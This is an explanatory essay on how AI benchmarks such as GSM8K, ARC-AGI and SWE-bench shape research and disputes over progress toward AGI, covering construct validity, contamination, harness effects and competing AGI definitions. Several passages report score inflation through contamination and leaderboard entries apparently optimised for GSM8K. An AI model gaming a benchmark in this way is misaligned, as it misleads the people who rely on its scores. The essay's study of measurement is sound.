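# How new AI benchmarks redirect research and start disputes about progress toward AGI

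## What a benchmark measures and what people mean by AGI

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and often with people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans broadly rather than at one job, though people disagree about what would count as a match. When current systems fail a prominent new benchmark, researchers work on closing the gap, and people argue about whether the failure means that AGI is far away. Once a system passes, they argue about whether AGI is close. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, counted goal definitions and benchmarks among the strongest drivers of scientific progress, so these arguments affect what people build.

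Much of the dispute about progress toward AGI depends on how well a benchmark score measures an ability and what the speaker means by AGI. Neither question has much to do with any particular system.

### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K is one of the simplest benchmarks. OpenAI released it with the paper *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) because language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) kept failing at multi-step arithmetic at the time.

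The tasks are 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total, 72. Contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem was included only if the two answers agreed. Each takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division.

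Scoring depends only on the final number. This makes marking easy to automate, but a model can get full credit for wrong reasoning that happens to produce 72, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged.

About 7,500 of GSM8K's problems are for training and 1,000 are for testing. The test problems are a held-out set, meaning that developers are supposed to keep them away from a system until the test so that they cannot prepare it for those exact questions. This rests on trust, since anyone can download the test questions. Other benchmark designers keep their test questions secret. Some sets are "semi-private", meaning that the designers don't publish the questions but do send them to an outside company's servers whenever they test that company's model.

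A model also needs software around it, called the harness, which sets its tools, its memory between steps and how it manages the text in front of it. A GSM8K score therefore always depends partly on choices made by the people running the test. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator, while *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* tested models on the same problems without one. When Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) ran GSM8K on many models for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they found that the standard settings cut some answers off in the middle of the reasoning, so they raised the limit from 256 tokens (chunks of text) to 1,000. The number of attempts also affects the score. Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions and a second model, a verifier, pick the best, which improved results about as much as making the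 model 30 times larger.

The last part is the human baseline, the human performance to which people compare the AI score. For GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues first estimated that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem. Zhang and colleagues later paid 14 people to solve as many as they could in 15 minutes, and they solved about four on average. A model that correctly answers 90% of the questions in a few minutes does worse than the hypothetical pupil but far better than the average participant.

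### From a score to an ability

Researchers can't measure reasoning directly, as they can height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such abilities "constructs", a social science term for theoretical quantities that researchers can only estimate from indicators. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. One way to check it is to compare correlations. If models' scores on one maths test correlate no more strongly with their scores on another maths test than with their scores on a history quiz, there is little reason to think that either maths test measures anything specifically mathematical.

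*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the task. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving word problems and the metric is an exact match with the correct number. A model that gets a problem wrong may have misread a phrase such as "half as many", chosen the wrong operation or made an arithmetic mistake, and the score doesn't distinguish between these errors. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school maths, but are less comfortable when people treat the result as a measure of "logical reasoning". They had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare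 results. The review excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its findings may not apply to the tests that get the most publicity.

Even a valid benchmark becomes less useful when it saturates, meaning that top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated that, with ordinary training on the full set, a model would need 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to solve 80% of GSM8K, about 57,000 times as many as their largest model had. But by June 2024 top models were scoring above 95%. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that up to 2% of the problems may contain serious errors, so a difference between 96% and 97% means little.

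Contamination is the presence of test tasks, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Language models train on text from the internet, which includes GSM8K. To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, and kept it unpublished. They checked that people could barely tell the two sets apart and that the new one was no harder. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and models more likely to generate GSM8K's questions word for word tended to drop more (a moderate correlation, with a squared Spearman coefficient of 0.36). The frontier models, the most capable at the time, barely dropped at all. Contamination had inflated some scores but didn't fully explain them, since Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, which it could not have seen.

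Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, also applies when no test questions have leaked. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters that reached 81.5% on GSM8K. The model was trained on the output of another language model, which had been prompted to take a grade-school problem and write ten similar ones, each with a short program that solves it. This was not dishonest, and the result is useful because it shows that such a small model can learn these problems. But a reader who associated 80% on GSM8K with large, broadly capable models would be misled by the score. Zhang and colleagues found a less innocent form of optimising for the benchmark among little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, many of which did much worse on the new questions.

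### Three definitions of AGI

Even if a test is valid, fresh and uncontaminated, people can draw opposite conclusions from its results if they mean different things by AGI. At least three meanings are in wide use.

The economic definition comes from OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The standard is performance at paid work, regardless of how the system acquired its skills or whether it can do things that nobody pays for. The definition doesn't specify, among other things, which humans the system must outperform or whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. OpenAI has relied on it less recently. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the company's mission to make AGI benefit humanity without repeating the definition, and Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the company's president,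 Greg Brockman, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

Chollet defines AGI by the ability to learn. *ARC-AGI-3*, by the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which he co-founded, describes AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet doesn't use skill itself as the measure because developers can "buy" it by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited practice. In his example, a program stores an enormous number of situations from a video game with the right move for each, and in a new situation uses the move for the most similar stored one. With enough entries it plays superbly, but it has learned almost nothing it could use elsewhere. Chollet therefore considers one system more intelligent than another if it reaches the same skill at the same unfamiliar task with less built-in knowledge and less practice. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* calls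 the economic definition "a useful goal" but says it measures the wrong thing. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how efficiently a system learns new skills.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI in cognitive terms, as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems in ten areas, including reasoning, working memory, the storage of new memories, vision and hearing. The areas come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from more than a century of ability testing. They describe AGI in this sense as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Physical skills do not count, so a system could qualify as AGI and still be unable to do much of the world's paid work.

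Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that such definitions describe separate quantities rather than rival estimates of one quantity, so further evidence about AI systems won't necessarily make them agree. In an invented example, a company builds 5,000 specialist programs, one for each of the main occupations, some of which control robots. It trains each on tens of millions of recorded examples and adds a dispatcher that sends every job to the right specialist. The system runs unsupervised and outperforms human workers at most paid work.

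Suppose a company builds a system of 5,000 specialist models that together outperform people at most economically valuable work. The system is AGI under OpenAI's charter. It fails Chollet's definition, because a person can work out the rules of a newly invented board game in ten minutes, while the company has to train another specialist on a million games. It also fails the cognitive definition, because it can't recall a story a week later or notice a wrong note in a tune. No employer ever paid for those abilities, so none of the specialists has them.

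Suppose this system scores 98% on a benchmark of accounting tasks. People who define AGI differently will accept the score but disagree about how much progress toward AGI it shows. Someone who uses the economic definition will count it as real progress because AI can now do one more kind of paid work. Someone who follows Chollet will count it as no progress because the system needed so many examples to learn the tasks. For Hendrycks and colleagues, the score would bear on only a few of the ten areas.

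### Moving the goalposts

Definitions also shift over time, which leads to the most familiar complaint in the field, that sceptics say a machine will be intelligent when it can do a particular task, then name a different task once a machine does it. Chollet quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who described a "chorus of critics" answering each new success with "that's not thinking". The opposite complaint is that the solved task never tested intelligence and only enthusiasts thought it did.

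The Computer History Museum lists Alan Turing, Claude Shannon, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy among the pioneers who treated chess as a marker of intelligence. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes a 1979 passage in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He expected that a program able to do so would have general intelligence, and might prefer talking about poetry to playing chess.

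In February 1996 Deep Blue, an IBM machine that could only play chess, won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, before losing the match. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, recorded the reactions. "I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, was willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking. The philosopher John Searle compared it to a pocket calculator. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, wondered what "the new arbitrary measure" would be and proposed the board game go, or filling out a tax form that gets past the auditors. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997.

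Chollet explains why chess failed as a test of machine intelligence. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general capacity for learning. Chess skill is therefore decent evidence of intelligence in a person. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, because its skill came from its engineers and very fast search. General abilities are enough to master chess but not necessary for it, and this distinction was easy to miss before chess machines existed.

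If that is right, Hofstadter was entitled to change his mind, and he did so openly by giving up a belief about chess. The goalpost complaint is fair against people who name a task as sufficient proof, see a machine pass, and then name a harder one without conceding anything, but not against people who keep the same target and replace a test that has stopped working. The ARC Prize Foundation says in advance that it will replace its tests, and calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target" that requires new tests as systems improve. Such a series ends only when its designers run out of tests that people pass and machines fail, so it is reasonable to ask them beforehand whether they would then accept that AGI had been reached.

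A critic can fairly dismiss a benchmark success as not real intelligence by pointing to the shortcut the system used and to a neighbouring task where it fails. Deep Blue is an easy case. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist McDermott (1997) observed that it could not even hold a conversation about the game it had just won. He thought this narrowness was the right reason to deny that the machine was intelligent, and that its "blind" search through millions of moves, the popular reason, was a bad one. The steps inside any intelligent computer will look blind up close, as do the firings of single neurons. Saying that Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess, he wrote, is like saying that an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

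A critic who said in 2024 that language models had only memorised the answers to GSM8K was making a fair complaint, because anyone could test for that shortcut with new problems. Zhang and colleagues did so and found some memorisation in several families of models, but very little sign of it in the best ones.

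## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: puzzles that language models could not solve

Researchers who suspected that language models had memorised GSM8K had to write new problems to check. Chollet wanted a benchmark in which every problem would be new from the start. He released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles, alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence*. People can usually solve the puzzles without practice, but language models kept failing them for about four years. The benchmark is now called ARC-AGI-1 because the ARC Prize Foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. By December 2026 AI systems had beaten both.

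### Skill that data can buy

Chollet cites OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2, as an example of skill gained through extensive training. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top players, but within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It also played a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100, whereas a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try.

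Chollet's formal definition of intelligence is a ratio. Roughly, a system's intelligence on a task is

GD / (P + E)

where GD is the generalisation difficulty (how far the task departs from what the system has prepared for), P is the relevant knowledge its developers built in, and E is the experience it needs to reach a set level of skill. Chollet averages this over many tasks. OpenAI Five has an enormous E, so it does badly however often it wins. Chollet concedes that nobody can fully measure P in practice. With ARC he tried to hold P and E roughly constant by design, so that a plain percentage could stand in for the ratio.

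Chollet couldn't simply reuse IQ tests, because developers can look at the questions, work out the solution themselves and write it into the program, as happened in the 1960s with ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles. He therefore wanted the test tasks to be new to the developers as well as to the system.

To control for prior knowledge, he limited the puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, which children have by about age four. This covers how objects persist and affect each other by contact, small quantities, and simple geometry such as symmetry. Solving the puzzles requires no language or facts about the world. To control for experience, he gave each puzzle its own rule and an average of only 3.3 examples of it. People made most of the puzzles by hand, because a developer could reverse-engineer a program that generated them.

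### One puzzle from examples to answer

In one of the puzzles Chollet illustrates, a red object moves toward a blue one. The puzzle below is a smaller, invented example of the same kind. It uses digits, as the version for language models does, with 0 for an empty cell, 1 for blue and 2 for red.

```
Example 1             Example 2           Test
input     output      input    output     input
000000    000000      0020     0000       00000
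200010    000210      0000     0000       10002
000000    000000      0000     0020       00000
                      0010     0010
```

In the first example, the red cell moves three places to the right. In the second, it moves two places down, so neither the distance nor the direction is fixed. Both times it stops right beside the blue cell, which stays where it is. A rule that fits both examples is that red moves toward blue until they touch. In the test grid, blue lies to the left of red, a direction that neither example shows, and the middle row of the answer is 12000.

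The solver has to produce the whole output grid, including its height and width, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, and the later competitions allow two. Real puzzles go up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours and often combine several ideas. People take about 30 seconds on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

Reported human scores on ARC-AGI-1 vary. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people tried the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) cites a study in which the average participant solved only 60.2% of the public evaluation tasks, although nearly every task was solved by at least one person. ARC-AGI-1 is therefore easy for humans in the sense that somebody can usually solve each puzzle without training, but a typical person doesn't get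 nearly all of them right.

### Brute force

Chollet suggested in 2019 that a solver might search for a program that turns each example input into its output. The crudest way is to list simple grid operations, such as rotating, cropping or moving an object until it hits something, and try them in every combination until one reproduces all the examples. The number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the program, and 100 operations can form 100 million sequences of four.

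The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, used only this kind of search and solved 20% of the private tasks. No entry that relied on deep learning, the technique behind language models, scored above 1%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on the public tasks. By early 2024 the record on the private tasks had risen only to 33%.

Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC scores had stalled because progress toward AGI had stalled, while companies trained ever larger models on ever more data. But they also reported that the 2020 competitors had together solved 49% of the private tasks, all by some form of brute-force search. A single system could therefore have gone from 20% to 49% without any new idea about intelligence, so the slow rise in the record was a poor gauge of progress toward AGI. Chollet and colleagues accepted that a large fraction of the tasks were so easy to solve by brute force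 that they gave little information about AGI.

### Training on the test puzzle

Test-time training broke the stalemate in 2024. A language model normally stops learning once its developers finish training it, but with this method it trains a little more on each new puzzle before it answers. The MindsAI team pioneered the method for ARC in 2023, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

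A puzzle comes with only a few solved examples, so the system first turns them into practice puzzles by setting one example aside as the question and keeping the others as examples. With the red and blue puzzle above, the model might see the move to the right and have to predict the move downward. The system then makes more practice puzzles by flipping, rotating and recolouring these, since "move until they touch" is still the rule in a mirror image. The model trains briefly on up to 250 of them. This training changes only a small set of parameters added to the model, called an adapter, and each original puzzle gets its own adapter. Finally, the model answers several flipped and rotated versions of the real question, and the system turns the answers back and uses the two most frequent as its two attempts.

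This raised a small model's accuracy on 80 tasks from 5% to 29%. The number of solved tasks fell by 55% without the flips, rotations and colour swaps, and by 38% when Akyürek and colleagues trained the model on single input-output pairs instead of practice puzzles.

Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, competing as the ARChitects, won the 2024 competition with 53.5% on the private tasks. (MindsAI reached 55.5% but chose not to publish its code, which the prize required.) The ARChitects also found a better way to choose between candidate answers. Their system lists the answers that the model considers reasonably likely, checks how likely each one looks after every flip, rotation and colour swap, and multiplies the probabilities:

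score(s) = P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × Pₘ(s)

Here P₁(s) is the probability of answer s under the first transformation, and so on. Suppose one candidate gets 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01, and another gets 0.3 three times. The first has the higher probability in two of the three versions, but the second wins because its product is 0.027 and the first's is only 0.0036. A correct answer should stay correct when the grid is turned upside down, so an answer that is very unlikely under one transformation is suspect. Franzen and colleagues later reached 71.6% on the public evaluation tasks for about two cents a task.

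These results partly supported Chollet. Ordinary language models that had to answer directly still did badly in 2024 (OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% on the semi-private tasks), and the systems that adapted to each puzzle did much better. But the successful systems also trained on generated practice puzzles, and Chollet had wanted puzzles for which nobody could produce practice data at will. By 2024 one researcher had written programs that generate endless variants of the 400 public training puzzles, and another group had released 400,000 synthetic puzzles in the ARC style. Franzen and colleagues used the variants but avoided other collections because they might contain near-copies of the evaluation puzzles. With this much practice data available, the E in Chollet's ratio was no longer small, and the percentage score no longer corrected for it.

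### The dispute over o3

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation announced results for o3, a reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering). ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private tasks with 6 samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took 172 times the computing power. Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered.

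OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Although the test is meant to be impossible to prepare for, the 2019 rules allowed this training. They gave every test-taker the whole training set, partly so that systems could learn core knowledge from it, and the hidden puzzles follow different rules from the training ones. The leading competition entries had trained on the same puzzles and on many synthetic ones. The training is a bigger problem when comparing o3 with people, who need no practice puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without the training and could not say how much it had helped.

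The cost is a better reason for doubt, at least about the higher score. By ARC Prize's revised estimate, the 87.5% run cost $4,560 per puzzle, compared with $26 for the smaller run and about $5 for a human solver. Almost any search method improves with more computing power. Earlier that year, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had reached 43% on the semi-private tasks by having GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per puzzle and keeping those that worked on the examples. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a method like Greenblatt's would reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Chollet's statement in the o3 announcement that nobody could get such results by giving GPT-4 more computing power, unless he meant GPT-4 without the software that tests its programs.

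o3's score of 75.7% is more defensible because o3 stayed within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, which also applied to Greenblatt. Accuracy alone is still a poor basis for comparing systems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC-AGI can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and confirmed that it was not the version ARC Prize had tested. The December scores are therefore evidence of what OpenAI could build, and people who took them to describe the released product were mistaken. The result still stands for the tested version, which solved three quarters of the hidden puzzles.

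Chollet also wrote that o3 was not AGI. It still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score perhaps under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, where he thought a smart person would get over 95%. This invites the complaint that he was moving the goalposts. That same month, he and his colleagues had called the poor scores of early 2024 "clear evidence" of what was holding back progress toward AGI. A critic could ask why high scores don't show that AGI is close, if low scores show that it is far off.

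His position is consistent if the test is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. In 2019 he had speculated that a system with human-level ARC scores could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he warned that this might prove as wrong as earlier hopes about chess. He later conceded that o3 had fixed what he considered the fundamental limitation of language models, their inability to recombine what they know when a new problem requires it. He speculated that o3 did this by searching through possible chains of reasoning, much as other systems search through programs. This explanation also allowed him to keep his earlier view, since he could count o3's success as a success for program search.

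Whether o3 had caught up with humans depends on which people it is compared with. In the cheaper setting, it scored 82.8% on the public evaluation tasks, far above the average participant's 60.2% but well below the two original testers' scores on the private tasks.

### ARC-AGI-2 and refinement loops

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. It has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but the puzzles need more steps of reasoning, and people take an average of about 300 seconds, up from 30. The new version also corrects some flaws in the testing. Four competitions had used the same 100 private puzzles, and the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores to participants, each of which revealed a little about the hidden answers. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private puzzles for scores during a competition and a separate 120 for the final ranking. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, and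 at least two people solved each one that ARC Prize kept.

Systems that had done well on the first version did much worse on the second. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists two of the best from 2025. Jeremy Berman's fell from 79.6% to 29.4%, and Pang's, which had solved the older puzzles at about a tenth of the cheaper o3 run's cost per puzzle, fell from 77.1% to 26.0%. The Tiny Recursive Model, an unusually small network that repeatedly revises its own answer, fell from 45% to 8%. Scores dropped partly because the new puzzles are harder, even for people. But people with no training could still solve them, so the second version restored the gap between people and AI that Chollet wanted to measure.

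Berman's and Pang's systems both use a refinement loop, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, consider the central theme of the year. On the red and blue puzzle, such a loop could go like this:

1. A language model writes many candidate rules, in English in Berman's system and in Python in Pang's. One of them is "move red three places to the right".
2. The system applies each candidate to the example inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs. This candidate gets the first example right and the second wrong.
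3. The model receives promising candidates together with their mistakes, and writes improved versions. One of these is "move red toward blue until they touch".
4. The system repeats the cycle until a candidate reproduces every example, then applies it to the test input.

The loop depends on the examples, which the system can use as an answer key any number of times. The loop is much less useful for work that nobody can check automatically, so success with this method on ARC is weak evidence that it would succeed on such work.

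The startup Poetiq built a loop of this kind around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize (2025) verified that it raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $30. Later that December, Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). A large part of these gains came from the harness rather than the model.

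Systems in the official competition had to run offline on limited hardware, so they could not use commercial models. The best entry of 2025, from the team NVARC, scored 24.03% at about $0.20 per puzzle. It used the ARChitects' form of test-time training with a large amount of synthetic data. The fourth-place entry scored 6.67%. Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching the 85% target was now mostly an engineering problem, but that reaching it efficiently still required new scientific ideas.

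Plain search could also still solve some of the puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 system without any neural network that scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Brute force could reach 49% on the first version, so the redesign seems to have removed much of the benchmark's vulnerability to search.

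### Gemini 3 and the colour code

When ARC Prize tests a language model, it gives the model grids of digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that thinks for longer, included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." These match ARC's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, and which cannot be worked out from the digits alone.

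The most likely explanation is that Gemini's training data included a good deal of ARC material and the model recognised the format, which is contamination in a broad sense. The colour code has been public since 2019, along with hundreds of puzzles and many people's solutions, so a model could easily learn it in training. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the contamination was accidental or deliberate.

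The quotation is not evidence that Gemini had seen the hidden puzzles or memorised any answers. Knowing the colour names doesn't help much in itself, since a puzzle is just as hard if 3 stands for purple, but familiarity with the kinds of rules that ARC's designers like to use might help. Chollet and colleagues think that the public and private puzzles are similar enough for a model to "overfit" to the whole genre without having seen a single test question. They believe that this raised scores on both versions but can't say by how much, and the quotation doesn't show this either. A better check would be the one that worked for GSM8K, this time using new puzzles with unfamiliar kinds of rules and an unfamiliar format.

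If Chollet and colleagues are right, keeping a puzzle secret isn't enough to make it new to a system. A system can have had a lot of relevant practice even if every hidden puzzle is unpublished and has its own rule.

### Above the target

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a year after NVARC's 24%. Four teams passed 85%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set fixed limits on computing, so the teams could not spend as much as o3's most expensive run had. They had therefore also solved the efficiency part of the problem, which had seemed to need new science.

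The top entries may not have involved much new science. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another of them, which scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. It runs an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder compressed to fit on four modest graphics processors. Several copies of the model write and test programs for a puzzle in separate workspaces, then a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder credits the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

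The entries ran offline, so the private puzzles never had to pass through an outside company's servers, and probably no one had trained on them. The winning score is good evidence that AI systems can solve new puzzles of this type cheaply, but weaker evidence that they can learn other things as efficiently. Open language models are also trained on public text, and may have learned this type of puzzle as well as Gemini has.

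Chollet wrote in 2019 that he had not established whether ARC scores predict performance at anything else. Aguilera Briones thinks that a definition so closely tied to one class of abstract puzzles may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning new skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. On that view, even a perfect version of the test would leave something out. ARC Prize has retired ARC-AGI-2 from its official competitions, and in ARC-AGI-3 it replaced the fixed examples with small interactive games that come without instructions.

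## SWE-bench: real software faults as a target for coding agents

Companies pay programmers to fix software faults, unlike solving coloured-grid puzzles, which has no practical use, so a benchmark made of such faults is relevant to the economic definition of AGI. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built one, *SWE-bench*, from faults that programmers had already fixed. The best model solved about 2% of the tasks in October 2023, and the best models solved 95% of a cleaned-up version by June 2026. AI got far better at programming in between, though not by as much as those two figures suggest.

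### From a bug report to a hidden test

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together in projects called repositories. A user who finds a fault writes a report, called an issue. Someone with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version. Many pull requests also add tests, short programs that check whether the fault is gone.

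Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They selected merged requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests before and after each fix and dropped every request in which no test went from failing to passing, leaving 2,294 tasks.

One of them comes from SymPy, a library for algebra:

```
Issue        kernS: 'kern' referenced before assignment
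             text = "(2*x)/(x-1)"
             expr = kernS(text)          (crashes)

Hidden test  assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)
```

The function kernS, which reads formulas typed as text, crashes on this one because it uses a variable named kern before giving it a value. The AI system gets the issue and all of SymPy's code from before the fix, but not the test. It has to find the function and fix the crash. The graders then apply its change and run the hidden test, which fails on the old code. They also rerun tests that passed before, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

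Claude 2, an Anthropic model, had the highest initial score, solving 1.96% of the tasks. The score was low partly because of the harness. Models couldn't run code or explore the repository, which has 438,000 lines on average. A keyword search picked some files for the model, which then had to write its whole change in a single response. In one setting, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%.

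### Agents and their tools

In March 2024 the startup Cognition launched Devin, an agent, or system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* cited its SWE-bench score as evidence of its ability. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen tasks, or 13.86%. It had up to 45 minutes per task and could run code, read the error messages and try again. Cognition compared this result with the 1.96% and 4.8% scored by earlier models, which could do none of these things. The comparison was better evidence that models benefit from seeing the results of their actions than that Devin had any special merit.

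An academic project soon came close to Devin's score with a model that anyone could pay to use. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) reasoned that language models need software designed for them, much as programmers need code editors. Their harness has a search command that returns at most 50 results and prompts the model to narrow its query if there are more. A file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, and an editor rejects any change that contains a syntax error. The harness also shortens older outputs to one line each so that they don't distract the model.

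With SWE-agent's tools, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of SWE-bench, compared with 1.31% using the original keyword search. On an easier subset of 300 tasks, it solved 18% with SWE-agent and 11% with an ordinary command line. Tools that suit people did not always help the model. With a search tool that stepped through results one at a time, as many code editors do, it scored 12%, lower than the 15.7% it scored with no search tool. This was because the model tended to look at every match.

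Other groups also built harnesses, and by August 2024 GPT-4's score on the 300-task subset ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

### The 500-task version

OpenAI used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, as one measure of how well a model can act on its own. Underestimating a model's ability was therefore a safety problem, and OpenAI suspected that many of the tasks were impossible. Cognition had already found one task whose hidden test checked for the exact wording of an error message that was not in the issue.

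OpenAI paid 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the tasks, with three people on each. They flagged 38.3% for vague issue descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn asked why a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning that the setting was out of date, in wording the maintainers had settled on in a later discussion. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer found a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. It released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

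With the same harness, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of quick tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original had underestimated models' abilities. The reviewers estimated that a developer who knew what to do would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks in Verified, and more than an hour for only 45. Even a perfect score would therefore mostly show that a model can make small repairs.

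### Training on tasks of the same kind

Fixing a fault that has tests is a verifiable task, meaning a computer can check the result automatically. The tests that score a model can therefore also train one. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) outlines the usual method: a model attempts a task, software runs the tests, and reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more likely. Researchers did not have enough tasks for this. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes SWE-Gym, one of the first open training collections, which had 2,438 tasks.

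Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, found a cheaper source by reversing the procedure. Instead of looking for faults that someone had fixed, they took working software and broke it:

1. An agent installs a repository and gets its existing tests to run.
2. A language model or a simple program damages the code, for instance by deleting a condition or undoing an old fix.
3. The system runs the tests and keeps the damage only if a test that used to pass now fails.
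4. A language model writes an issue describing the symptoms.

This produced 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work. Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt some of the tasks, then trained a smaller open model, Qwen 2.5 Coder, on 5,016 of Claude's successful attempts. The smaller model's score on Verified rose by 33.4 points to 40.2%. The team had left out SWE-bench's 12 repositories, so the gain can't have come from training on the benchmark's own code.

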